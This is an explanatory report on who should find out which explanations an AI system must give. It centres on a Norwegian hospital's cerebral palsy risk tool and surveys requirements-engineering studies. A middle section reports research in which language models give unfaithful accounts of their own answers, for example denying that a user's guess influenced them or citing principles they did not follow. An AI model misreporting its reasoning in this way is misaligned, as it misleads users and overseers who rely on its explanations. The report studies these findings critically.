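# Who should find out which explanations an AI system must give: developers, users or post-deployment teams

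## What it means to find out which explanations an AI system must give

Explainability is the property of a software system that lets people understand what matters to them about it, such as why it produced a result or what data it used. Interest in the topic has grown with machine learning, because a model that learned its behaviour from examples seldom comes with reasons a person can read. Researchers have developed many techniques for computing explanations, but before a team can choose among them, someone has to find out what people need to understand about the system. Requirements engineers, who work out what software must do, call this elicitation. The next step is specification, which means writing the findings down precisely enough that others can build the system and check it against them.

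It is unsettled who should find out which explanations an AI system must give. In *Clinicians don't know what explanations they need*, a draft about a tool at a Norwegian hospital, Sporsem, Finserås and Strümke (2025) ask, "Who is responsible for eliciting explanations?" Answering this question requires some terms, which can be tested on a scene from that hospital.

### From a need to a checked feature

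Hanne, a physiotherapist, had just examined a three-month-old infant for early signs of cerebral palsy (CP), a disorder of movement. She and two colleagues were optimistic overall but had noticed some slightly concerning signals. A researcher then showed her the output of a machine-learning model that had analysed a three-minute video of the infant. It read "Total CP risk score 1%". The score matched her assessment, but it bothered her because it did not reflect her doubt. She asked whether she could "see what the model has seen" in the video.

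Her question expresses an explanation need, a gap in someone's understanding of a system that they want filled. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, also trace the need for an explanation to a lack of understanding, which may concern a decision, an event inside the system or how to do something with it. Builders cannot work directly from such a need, because a remark like Hanne's can be read in several ways. She might have wanted to know which movement patterns the model had learned to associate with cerebral palsy, or only where in the video to look. The development team, which was building an application around the finished model, decided that she wanted to know where to look.

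From that reading they derived an explainability requirement, a statement for builders of what a system must make understandable, to whom and in what situation. The application had to show clinicians which moments of the video mattered for the score. The team therefore built a timeline that plots the predicted risk for each window of about five seconds. Two weeks later, they checked the timeline with a second infant, whose total risk the model put at 8%. Hanne and a colleague went to the final 30 seconds, where it showed some signs of cerebral palsy, and pointed out a clenched fist and the position of a foot. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," she said.

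The team made this check informally, by watching what users did. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) want the requirement itself to state who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form and detail, and by what criteria a tester can accept the result. Their example of a requirement that fails this standard called for explanations inside a mathematics app to make the interface "easier to understand". It listed tooltips and clear error messages as options, but didn't specify which parts of the interface confused people or how anyone could tell that the confusion had gone. For the hospital tool, a requirement that a tester could confirm in minutes might read: after a clinician has recorded a treatment decision, the application displays the predicted risk for each five-second window and lets the clinician replay any window.

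Careful wording does not settle whether the timeline was the right thing to build. Obaidi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, who ranked correctness among the most important properties of an explainability requirement. The researchers left it out of their ten core properties, however, because nobody can judge correctness from the text alone, without access to the actual need and the situation of use. A requirement based on a misread need can therefore pass every check on its wording and still produce a useless feature, so it matters who elicits the requirement.

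A user's need for explanation can be met in more than one way. Obaidi and colleagues distinguish requirements for a direct reply to the user, for an explanation inside the application, and for a change to the system so that the question no longer arises.

### Two definitions and four questions

Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, started from the observation that it was often unclear what people meant when they demanded explainability. Their answer was a sentence with slots: a system S must be explainable for a target group G, in a context C, with respect to an aspect Y of an explanandum X. "Explanandum" is the philosophers' word for the thing that needs explaining. With the slots filled for Hanne's case, the sentence becomes:

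> When clinicians who screen infants review a score after their own examination, the risk-prediction application must explain which moments in the video matter for that score.

Here the explanandum is the risk score, and the aspect is where in the video the score comes from. Explaining another aspect of the score, such as the movement patterns behind it, would require a different feature.

The target group matters just as much. Bohlender and Köhl describe a car navigation system that leads a driver off the motorway and straight back on because it has received a message about an accident. An engineer could find the reason in the log of traffic messages. The log would explain nothing to most drivers, but a symbol on the map might be enough for them.

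Context covers the situation in which the explanation has to work, including how much time people have. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) points out that this situation may differ from the one that raised the question. In its example, a man fails to get coffee from a smart machine, gives up, and receives the explanation later through an app on his phone.

The slot sentence shortens the definition by Köhl and colleagues. As Leue and colleagues set out, the full version also includes a means M that can produce the explanation. Bohlender and Köhl had already allowed this means to be the system itself, another system or a human expert, and they counted a printed manual as an example.

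In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) made the source of the explanation explicit. They reviewed 229 papers and discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists. Their definition involves a system S, one aspect X of that system, an addressee A and a context C. S is explainable in this respect, for this addressee and context, exactly when some explainer E provides a body of information I through which A can understand X in C. The letters differ from those used earlier, and X now stands for the aspect. For the hospital tool, E is the application and I is the series of risk values along the timeline.

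Chazette and colleagues objected that the earlier account left open what exactly needs explaining. The objection is only partly fair, because the slot sentence has a place for the aspect to be explained, and their own definition also leaves each project to fill in that aspect. In practice, they add a reminder to decide who or what will do the explaining, and with which information.

Whether software counts as explainable can depend on who is meant to receive the explanation. In *Explainable software systems*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022) describe a diagnosis system whose findings a physician can understand but a patient cannot, so the physician has to explain them to the patient. The system is explainable if the physician is the intended addressee, but not if the system itself has to explain the findings to the patient.

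Both definitions require understanding, which is a stricter standard than satisfaction. Bohlender and Köhl insist that merely feeling that one has understood is not enough. By that standard, the second visit to the clinic was encouraging but inconclusive, because Sporsem and colleagues report that the comparison increased the clinicians' trust in the model, and people can trust a model they have misunderstood.

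For everyday use, Balasubramaniam and colleagues broke the definitions down into four questions, which Sporsem and colleagues summarise. These questions correspond to the slots as follows.

| Question | Köhl and colleagues | Chazette and colleagues | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| To whom? | target group G | addressee A | clinicians who screen infants |
| What? | aspect Y of explanandum X | aspect X of the system | the moments in the video that matter for the score |
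| In what situation? | context C | context C | review of the score after their own examination |
| Who explains? | means M, in the full definition only | explainer E, giving information I | the application, through its timeline |

Answering all four questions does not guarantee a usable requirement. In *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context* (2025), Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues tried a template from Balasubramaniam and colleagues on software for operating theatres. The template is a sentence with a slot for the answer to each question. The original requirement was that the system catch errors and log meaningful messages. The rewritten one specifies a surgeon who wants explanations of such errors from a visual display, "in an intuitive and understandable framework". Including the surgeon is an improvement, but "intuitive"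 is one of the words that Obaidi and colleagues tell writers to avoid, because nobody can measure it.

The four questions include who explains, but they leave out who finds out the answers to the other three.

### What XAI methods supply

Much of the technical work on explanation is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). XAI methods compute which inputs influenced a model's output. SHAP divides the credit for one output among the inputs, LIME fits a simpler model that approximates the original near a single case, and Grad-CAM highlights the image regions that most influenced a classification. Researchers call a method local if it explains individual cases and global if it describes the model as a whole.

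These methods provide one kind of explanation. *Peeking Outside the Black-Box* (Droste, Deters and colleagues, 2024) names three others that XAI research usually overlooks: what happens to personal data, how to operate the system, and what the specialist terms mean. The paper does not claim that this list is complete. Its hypothetical example is an image-recognition tool for suspicious patches of skin. A dermatologist wants to know why the tool arrived at one diagnosis and not another, and needs little help with vocabulary. A patient using the same tool at home may first need to know how to take a usable photograph. The example shows how a team that starts from the available methods can overlook explanations that a user needs.

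Hanne's timeline came from none of these methods. It plots the model's predictions window by window but doesn't show the reasons behind them. Sporsem and colleagues therefore describe the prediction as enriched with information rather than explained in the strict sense. The timeline still qualifies as an explanation under the definition by Chazette and colleagues, but it explains only a narrow aspect, since it just shows a clinician where in the video the predicted risk rises.

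### Why more explanation can make a system worse

Requirements engineers class explainability, like security and usability, as a non-functional requirement, which concerns how well or in what manner a system works rather than what it does. The hospital model's function is to turn a video into a risk score, and it would do that with or without a timeline. The distinction becomes less clear once building starts, because a team can only provide explainability through functions, such as the timeline.

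Chazette and Schneider (2020) say in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement* that such requirements are awkward because people disagree about whether a system meets them, the answer depends on the situation, and work on one can damage another. They call explainability a double-edged sword for this last reason. They surveyed 107 software users in Brazil and Germany and coded 177 remarks about the drawbacks of explanations. About 27% concerned unnecessary information, 16% interference with use, such as cluttered screens and interruptions, 14% the worry that explanations would hinder understanding, and 9% lost time. Two thirds of the respondents wanted explanations only when they asked for them.

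The respondents were mostly confident with technology and had everyday applications in mind, so the percentages are weak evidence about clinicians. The mechanism applies to clinicians more easily, since they also need time to read explanations. Chazette and colleagues also found reports in the literature of a more serious harm, that explanations lead users to agree with incorrect suggestions. Other harms are invisible to users. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) lists performance, security and development cost among the qualities that explanations can damage. A team therefore cannot avoid elicitation by explaining everything, because it has to choose which explanations to give based on what its users lack.

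### Four meanings of "responsible"

The question of who is responsible for explanations runs together four jobs that different people can hold.

Finding out which explanations an AI system must give means interviewing people, watching them work, or showing them something and noting what they ask. In the hospital, the development team did this with the help of researchers' observations.

Whoever has the final say decides what users really need when opinions differ. Bohlender and Köhl give this authority to the target group, since its members have to understand. For end users, however, they suggest consulting psychology and the cognitive sciences on what counts as understanding. A development team with a small budget also has a say, because it decides what to build next.

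The explainer is whoever or whatever supplies the explanation, such as the application, a physician at the bedside or a support line employee. The explainer doesn't need to have helped find out what to explain.

Answering for a missing explanation means being the party that a court, a regulator or an angry patient can hold to account when no adequate explanation is given. Legal duties belong under this meaning, and they can fall on an organisation that never spoke to a user. Answering for a missing explanation is different from answering for the decision itself. Clinicians are accountable for a wrong diagnosis, which was the main reason the hospital's developers expected them to want explanations, but they are not necessarily to blame if the software provides none.

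Sporsem and colleagues write that responsibility "fell to" the software team, meaning that the team did the elicitation. They are describing what happened at one hospital, and they say that a single case does not generalise. Whether the software team should do this work is a separate question.

### The parties, and two meanings of "after deployment"

Chazette and colleagues adopt a list of five groups with a stake in explanations. Users, such as physicians and loan officers, work with the system's output. Affected people, such as patients and loan applicants, are those the system helps to make decisions about, and they may never use it themselves. Deployers are the organisations that use the system in their work, here the hospital. Regulators set and enforce the rules. Developers build the system.

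"Developers" is too broad a term here, because the people who train a model and the team that builds software around it can be different groups with different skills, and often only the software team meets the users. The list also has no separate place for post-deployment teams, the support, operations and monitoring staff who look after a system once people depend on it. Chazette and colleagues count both the people who design software and those who maintain it as software engineers, but a support desk may hear complaints that never reach a designer.

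"Post deployment" can mean after the hand-over, when a trained model passes to the team that will build the application, or after the release, when users begin to work with the finished product. Months or years can separate the two. The hospital's model was complete in 2022, but its clinicians were still trying out a prototype in the second half of 2024, under a research arrangement that let them see a prediction only after they had decided on treatment.

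Sporsem and colleagues ask whether the main responsibility for explainability requirements will rest with "the developer team in charge post deployment of the model". Here "post deployment" means after the model has been handed over to a software team. Their study follows that team from the day it received the model until a running application was complete. Readers who take the phrase in its more common sense will think the draft is about support desks and monitoring staff, whom the study did not cover.

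## The view that users should say what needs explaining

If an explanation need is a gap in someone's understanding, the obvious person to ask is the one who has the gap. On this view, users decide what an AI system must explain, and requirements engineers are responsible for asking good questions and recording the answers accurately.

One argument for this view is that users know things developers don't. Hanne could tell that a score of 1% left out her doubt because she had just examined the infant, and nobody on the software team could have learned that from the model's output. Users also bear more of the consequences, since clinicians answer for a wrong diagnosis and programmers usually don't. Finally, a team needs users to find out whether an explanation works. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) adopts a definition under which an explanation is meaningful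 only if its intended recipient understands it, and nobody can check that without involving the recipient.

*Explainable AI* (2017) cites Alan Cooper's complaint that programmers in charge of design end up designing software for themselves, and argues that most AI researchers were doing the same with explanations. It recommends drawing on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and evaluating explanations on people. This is a reason not to let programmers decide which explanations a system must give, but it doesn't show that users should decide.

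Users also differ in what they can judge. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes a layperson who finds a medical explanation convincing because of its technical terms, where a doctor might recognise flawed reasoning. The layperson still knows best what puzzled them, but the doctor's judgement of the explanation's quality counts for more.

### What people want explained

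For *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024), Droste, Deters and colleagues asked 84 people about the three programs each had used most recently. They asked what had frustrated or confused people and what else people would like to know. They avoided asking whether people wanted explanations, because people tend to say yes to that question. Three researchers found 315 explanation needs in the answers and sorted them into five types.

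| Type of need | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 50.5% | how to set a filter that sorts e-mail into folders |
| System behaviour | 30.2% | why the events in a shared calendar would not open |
| Domain knowledge | 8.6% | what a setting called "experimental sharpening" means |
| Privacy and security | 7.3% | which personal data the program stores |
| User interface | 3.5% | why some functions moved after an update |

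Only 15 of the 315 needs concerned an algorithm or its output, which is what XAI methods explain. Most respondents had messengers, office programs, streaming services and websites in mind, so the shares don't reliably show what clinicians want to know about a risk score. The shares also varied widely within everyday software. Interaction accounted for 75% of the needs in productivity and creativity programs but only two of the ten in systems software, such as password managers.

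Some respondents asked for an explanation directly, for instance of how to quote a group message and then reply to it. Others only remarked that certain functions were not obvious, and the researchers decided that this implied a need for explanation. The coders agreed well on which answers qualified (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But even in this study, which left people as free as possible to speak for themselves, the coders had to turn some remarks into needs that an engineer could work with.

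### How the method of asking changes the answer

The classification can also serve as a list that reminds people what they might want to know. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, tested this use at a large German IT consultancy whose staff already used a web-based personnel management program. They held two focus groups of six people each, interviewed 18 employees individually and ran an online survey. Of the 895 people who opened the survey, 277 finished it, and 188 gave usable answers.

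One focus group and nine of the interviewees saw the list before they named any needs. The other group and the other nine interviewees answered open questions first, then saw the list and could add more needs. The survey used the second order because it had produced more needs per person in the earlier sessions. In the table below, the rows "before the list" and "after the list" describe the same people. A personnel hour is an hour of anyone's time, including the moderator's.

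| Method | When people named needs | People | Distinct needs | Per person | Per personnel hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | before the list | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Focus group | after the list, in addition | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Focus group | with the list from the start | 6 | 23 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Interviews | before the list | 9 | 96 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Interviews | after the list, in addition | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
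| Interviews | with the list from the start | 9 | 105 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| Survey | before the list | 188 | 327 | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| Survey | after the list, in addition | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

(The paper prints the hourly rates in base 60, so its 12:42 means 12.7. Its running text credits that figure to interviews that began with the list, but the counts in its table place it with interviews that had no list.)

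Interviews did best by either measure. Nine people interviewed individually named 96 distinct needs before seeing any list, about five times as many as six people in a group discussion. They named another 37 after seeing the list. This took about four more personnel hours, so the rate was roughly nine needs an hour, close to the survey's. None of the nine mentioned privacy or security before seeing the list, but afterwards they named three such needs.

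Obaidi and colleagues recommend showing the list late, because people who see it too early may think only within its categories. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the list helps. The nine interviewees who saw the list at the start were a separate group, and the researchers ran no significance tests. Those who saw it late also had two chances to answer, so a second round of open questions might have produced some of the same gain.

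The methods also turned up largely different needs. With the late list, 105 of the 133 needs from the interviews appeared in neither the survey nor the focus group, and 336 of the 364 needs from the survey appeared nowhere else, even though all the participants worked for one company and were describing the same program. Part of the difference may come from the coding, since a single engineer decided when two remarks expressed the same need and consulted a colleague only in doubtful cases. But if the figures are even roughly right, nearly 200 respondents and a set of interviews were far from identifying everything the staff wanted explained. A company that asks its users what needs explaining therefore learns only some of their needs, and which ones it learns depends partly on the method it chooses. The researchers advise combining interviews with a survey.

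The survey can also help a team decide which needs to address first, though the paper's focus on distinct needs obscures this. About 23% of the needs people mentioned were repeats, and one came up 17 times. Obaidi and colleagues count this as redundancy, but a team with money for three explanations would probably want to know which need that was.

In the interviews with the late list, 16 of the 133 needs fell under "feature missing" because people asked about something the program could not do, not for an explanation. The personnel program was not a machine-learning system, and the researchers caution that needs may differ for AI-driven or security-critical software.

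### Asking people to read a description first

Everyone at the consultancy was talking about software they already used. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2027; preprint November 2026), Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues tried a written description instead. They used use cases, which set out step by step how a person reaches a goal with a system, how the system responds and what happens if something goes wrong. Teams can write them before any prototype exists.

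The participants were 13 employees of a German grid operator, all with a technical background. Each read 12 use cases. Six described Envilio, an electrical grid design program that the company had only recently introduced, and six described Microsoft Teams, which everyone there knew. A tool showed each use case with a text field beside every step, and participants typed in the field whenever they wanted an explanation at that step. They had heard about the five types of need beforehand. The exercise took 40 to 50 minutes, and half the participants began with Envilio so that practice would not favour one program.

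Two coders divided the notes into 173 points and, with a third to settle disputes, discarded 20 that expressed no need, such as "very good". That left 153 needs, or about 12 per person. The interviews at the consultancy had produced a similar number per person but also took an interviewer's time. System behaviour accounted for the most needs, with 67, followed by interaction, with 52. Only one need concerned the user interface, as expected, since the text doesn't show the screen.

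Envilio accounted for 105 of the needs and Teams for 48, although the Teams descriptions had more steps (76 against 67). Envilio may have raised more questions because people had not yet learned it, or because it is a specialist's tool while Teams has to make sense to almost anyone. The study cannot separate these explanations, but either is consistent with the view that users can respond to a description of something unfamiliar.

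To find out whether the notes were clear, Burgath and colleagues compared how the two coders had classified them. The coders chose the same label 76.3% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers corrected for it. With six possible labels (the five types and "no need"), two people choosing at random would agree one time in six, and the corrected score is

κ = (0.763 − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6) ≈ 0.72,

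which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. It is an indirect measure of clarity. Both coders would probably have put Hanne's question under system behaviour without knowing what she meant by it. Agreement on the type of a need leaves most of the specification to do.

The larger gap is that nobody has checked whether these needs arise in real use. Burgath and colleagues plan to do so, and to find out whether prototypes would bring out the same needs. They also took their descriptions from finished programs, so their study only simulates early development. Sporsem and colleagues, who deny in the title of their draft that clinicians know what explanations they need, would expect the stated needs not to match those that arise in use.

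### Letting users question the system while they work

Users could ask the system questions when something puzzles them, and the system could answer, so nobody would have to predict the questions or compile a complete list in advance. This would also suit the many respondents to Chazette and Schneider's survey who wanted explanations only on request.

The idea predates today's chatbots. *Questioning the AI* (2020) proposed building interactive explanations around users' questions, partly because people explain things to each other this way, picking one or two causes out of many and fitting them to what the listener already believes. *Identifying Explanation Needs* suggests that a system could even explain before the user asks, using signs of confusion to time the explanation.

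Large language models have made a more ambitious version of this view conceivable. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) describe a multi-turn conversation in which the model infers what the user knows and where they are confused, and adapts its explanations to fit. They compare the model to a good teacher. In one of their hypothetical examples, a chess program infers that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and sets puzzles to match. In such a system, elicitation, specification and explanation would happen in one conversation.

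Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledge several drawbacks. A conversation may miss important behaviour, particularly if the model is deceptive, so they consider other methods better suited to high-stakes, safety-critical uses. Controlled comparison is difficult because the user's replies are part of the method. A conversation also leaves nothing that several people can examine together, so they suggest ending with a written summary. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the related objection that the result depends on the path the conversation takes. This matters to anyone who has to accept or reject a finished system, because two clinicians who question the same score may come away with different accounts of it, and a tester who has read both transcripts still doesn't know how a third conversation will go.

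*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of explanations. People who used the conversational interface understood the AI system better and trusted it more. But both groups relied on the system more than they should have, and being able to ask freely did not make people better at noticing when to doubt its answers. Conversations powered by language models made the overreliance worse.

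### Whether a model's account of its own answer is true

Letting users specify their needs by asking questions therefore depends heavily on the quality of the answers. Researchers call a model's explanation of its own output faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model writes its explanation by the same process that produced its answer, and has no separate access to how it reached that answer. Users who ask it questions cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful or only plausible.

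Researchers can test what an explanation has to mention by changing the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man called Jordan who stays late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose a model first answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If adding only the word "secretly" makes it answer that he wants the credit, a faithful explanation of the new answer has to mention that word.

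In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues applied such a test to eleven leading models in October 2026. They asked questions about trivia and common misconceptions and added a guess from the user. Each model had to end its response by naming any supplied information that its answer depended on. They then ran each question four more times without the guess. They counted the guess as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four reruns.

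When the guess had influenced the answer, nine of the eleven models named it in only 1% to 31% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5 mini named it in 71%, but also in 65% of the cases where the guess had made no difference. On a score that weighs both kinds of error equally and gives random answers 0.50, the best model reached 0.66. Even on the misconceptions, at most 12% of wrong guesses influenced the answer. But those are the cases in which a user most needs to know, and a user who asked whether the model had simply taken their word for it would usually have been told, falsely, that it had not.

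Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, come to a friendlier conclusion by asking something else: does an explanation help an observer predict what the model will do next? They showed an observer, which was itself a language model, a case and the answer that the model under test had given, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The observer then predicted the answer for a similar patient, once with the model's explanation and once without. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

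gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, it removes a third of the errors, so the gain is 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped about two to four percentage points more than explanations of the same answer by models from other families. That small margin suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

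The same study found that 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because an explanation can convey a model's usual criteria fairly well and still omit the factor that decided a particular answer. Researchers studying a model's general behaviour can accept such omissions, but a clinician treating a particular patient can't tell from the wording whether the explanation she is reading is misleading. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough assurance where safety is critical.

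Studies of medical questions add to this concern. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports systematic unfaithfulness in three leading commercial models on two medical reasoning tasks. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examines models that answer a clinical question correctly but cite concepts that did not determine the answer. Checking the diagnosis would not reveal the bad explanation in such cases.

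People often want to know why a system did not choose something else, and the findings on such explanations are mixed. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to pick among several entries, such as films, and to name what was missing from one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the text already contained the supposedly missing fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. With three models and four options, this shifted the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so the stated reason seemed to have some influence on the choice. The same comparison gave no reliable effect with six options or with three other models.

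Evidence that larger models explain themselves more faithfully is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) links each doubling of model size to a rise of 12 percentage points in faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues found a clear rise with size in one open family of models but no clear trend among proprietary ones. Targeted training looks more promising. Cheah and colleagues rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted word or phrase if and only if it had changed the answer. The correlation between an insertion's influence and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, but the improvement carried over only weakly from one kind of insertion to another.

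Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on the results of their own reruns, which raised the models' scores on users' guesses to between 0.85 and 0.90. One of these models still erred in about one in six responses across several kinds of information. The training hardly helped with notes in the system prompt, the instructions a deployer can place before the conversation, which the user often cannot see.

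For now, computing an explanation seems safer than relying on the model's own. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared both on the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Explanations from probing the model afterwards were more faithful than the model's own, and hybrids of the two did about as well as probing. Herrewijnen and colleagues would let a language model put computed results into plain words, but would have the wording checked, because the model can distort the results. For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend rerunning the model without the information in question.

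The danger is smaller where users can test the answer. Half of the needs that Droste and colleagues collected concerned how to operate or navigate a program, and someone who asks how to set up an e-mail filter will soon discover whether the instructions work. Users can't test an answer about why a model gave a certain score in the same way. For such questions, someone has to decide before release which computations the system can perform when a user asks. Hanne needed no help to ask her question, but a team had to build the timeline before the application could answer it.

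## The view that the development team must find out, and the hospital study behind it

Hanne's question led to a new feature because a development team was there to hear it and could build an answer. A second view generalises from this case: the development team should find out which explanations users need. Users often discover this only when they have the system in front of them, and the development team is usually in charge of the system then.

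The argument rests largely on the Norwegian hospital study, which exists in two versions. The 2025 draft covered two infants and left the question of responsibility open. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed the same team through nine infants and gave developers firmer advice. The versions also order the events differently. In the draft, Hanne asked her question about the first infant, and the timeline was ready for the second. In the final version, the first infant's score drew only a shrug, Hanne asked her question about the second, and the timeline came with the third. The final version is the better guide because it draws on a longer record.

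### A finished model without a satisfactory explanation

Over 17 years, St. Olavs University Hospital in Trondheim and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) led clinical studies that collected 557 videos of infants being screened for cerebral palsy. Infants are screened because of complications during pregnancy or birth. Nine out of ten don't have the disorder, but screening can continue until they are six. No known biomarker allows an early diagnosis, and specialists can usually diagnose the disorder confidently only when a child is between one and two. Earlier detection would help because treatment works better while an infant's brain is still highly adaptable.

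Few clinicians can recognise the early signs, and in Norway most of them work at the largest hospitals, so some families travel a long way. One clinician said of the skill, "you get this gut feeling, this suspicion, from observing the child." A model that could assess a parent's smartphone video might reach more families. But if the specialists can't fully explain their own judgements, developers have no agreed list of reasons to compare with the model's.

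Once the model was finished, researchers tried to explain it with XAI methods. They got the methods to work, but the results didn't satisfy the clinicians. The team then decided to build an application that would let the clinicians use the model.

The team consisted of a software developer, a data scientist working as a second developer, two XAI researchers, and a product owner who was building a startup to sell the system. Two data scientists who had helped train the model advised them, and three clinicians tested the application. Sporsem and Finserås followed the work for 18 months through interviews and 73 hours of observation in the clinic.

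European rules on medical devices would normally have kept an unapproved tool out of the clinic, but research funding allowed the team to treat the trial as research. In June 2024, the head of the clinic agreed to include ten infants, and the team recruited nine. The team recorded a three-minute video of each infant, ran it through the model and showed the clinicians the prediction after they had decided on further treatment. The clinicians then gave feedback in a meeting, and the team chose what to build before the next infant arrived.

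### A bare score, shown to provoke questions

The team first tried interviews and mock-ups, but did not learn from either what the clinicians needed explained. One likely reason is that the subject was unfamiliar. Sporsem and colleagues note that terms such as "explainable AI", and even "AI system", were new to many of the people they spoke to. Interviews had worked much better at the German consultancy, where people described a program they already used.

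The team then built the simplest working prototype of the application, which displayed only a total risk score. The team left out any explanation on purpose, hoping the clinicians would notice what was missing. When the clinicians saw the score for the first infant, they shrugged. If the team had stopped there, it might have concluded that they needed no explanation. With the second infant, Hanne asked to see the data the model had used.

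Observation in the clinic also showed that colleagues sometimes disagreed about an infant, which her question had not mentioned. They could go back to the child or the video and point to a foot or a fist, but a percentage alone gave them nothing to point to. The timeline gave them specific moments to point to, because it divided the three-minute video into 36 windows and showed which ones the model rated as risky.

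The developers expected the clinicians to ask next why the model had rated those windows as risky, which is the kind of question XAI methods are meant to answer. But the clinicians accepted the tool without a detailed answer and replayed the video to judge the movements for themselves.

The eighth infant was a harder test because the model put the risk at 76%, whereas the clinicians considered it low. Without the timeline, they could only have accepted or dismissed the number, but with it they could look at the moments the number was based on. Sporsem and colleagues report that clinicians sometimes worked out explanations for why they disagreed with the model. Nobody could know yet whether the model or the clinicians were right, because a confident diagnosis was still months or years away.

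### Whether the trust was warranted

The study's main finding is that clinicians were willing to trust the predictions once they could investigate them. This is based on what three clinicians at one hospital said and did in the cases of nine infants. It is reasonable evidence that the timeline made the tool more acceptable to them, but it doesn't show that they were right to trust it.

Trust also differs from reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, describes trust as a willingness to rely on a system, and overreliance as behaviour that may result from too much trust. Sporsem and Finserås could observe clinicians' willingness to rely on the system but not their actual reliance, because the clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment. This rule protected the infants, but it also meant that the study could not test whether the timeline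 would have kept wrong predictions from leading to wrong decisions.

Nine infants are also too few to show whether the predictions could be trusted. If each infant had a one in ten chance of having cerebral palsy, there is about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that none of them had it, so the clinicians may never have seen the model assess an infant with the disorder. The developers had tested the model before the study began, but testing the model alone cannot show whether clinicians using the timeline can tell its correct predictions from its wrong ones.

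Other medical studies suggest this is hard. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with help from a language model. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

Growing acceptance can be just as hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs, over more than 100,000 scans. At first they rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking. How often they consulted the AI doesn't show which happened, because the least engaged quarter (8.3% engagement rate) accepted its positive findings about as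 often as the most engaged quarter (44.5%).

For reasons like these, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that trust, reliance and acceptance are poor targets for clinical AI. A system can score well on all three without benefiting patients, and clinicians can use a system well in ways these measures miss. For the hospital tool, more informative measures would be whether infants with cerebral palsy got treatment sooner and whether other families could leave screening earlier.

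Sporsem and colleagues acknowledge that the timeline could mislead clinicians. A clinician who sees a clenched fist in a high-risk window may assume that the model reacted to the fist, although it may have reacted to something else in the same five seconds. Hanne's remark that she could now compare what she saw with "what the model sees" already assumes too much, because the timeline shows only when the predicted risk was high. Clinicians who believe that the model reasons as they do may give it too much weight and assume that they missed something when it disagrees with them.

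This danger supports a more demanding standard. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let practitioners understand how a model arrives at a recommendation, so that they can decide whether to keep or change their own judgement. If the 76% had come from an irrelevant feature of the video, such as the camera angle, a clinician who knew this would have good reason to disregard the score. With only the timeline, she could see that the movements looked normal, but she couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or had detected something she couldn't see. The hospital team had tried and failed to supply explanations of the model, so the timeline may have been the best feature available, but clinicians would still need an explanation.

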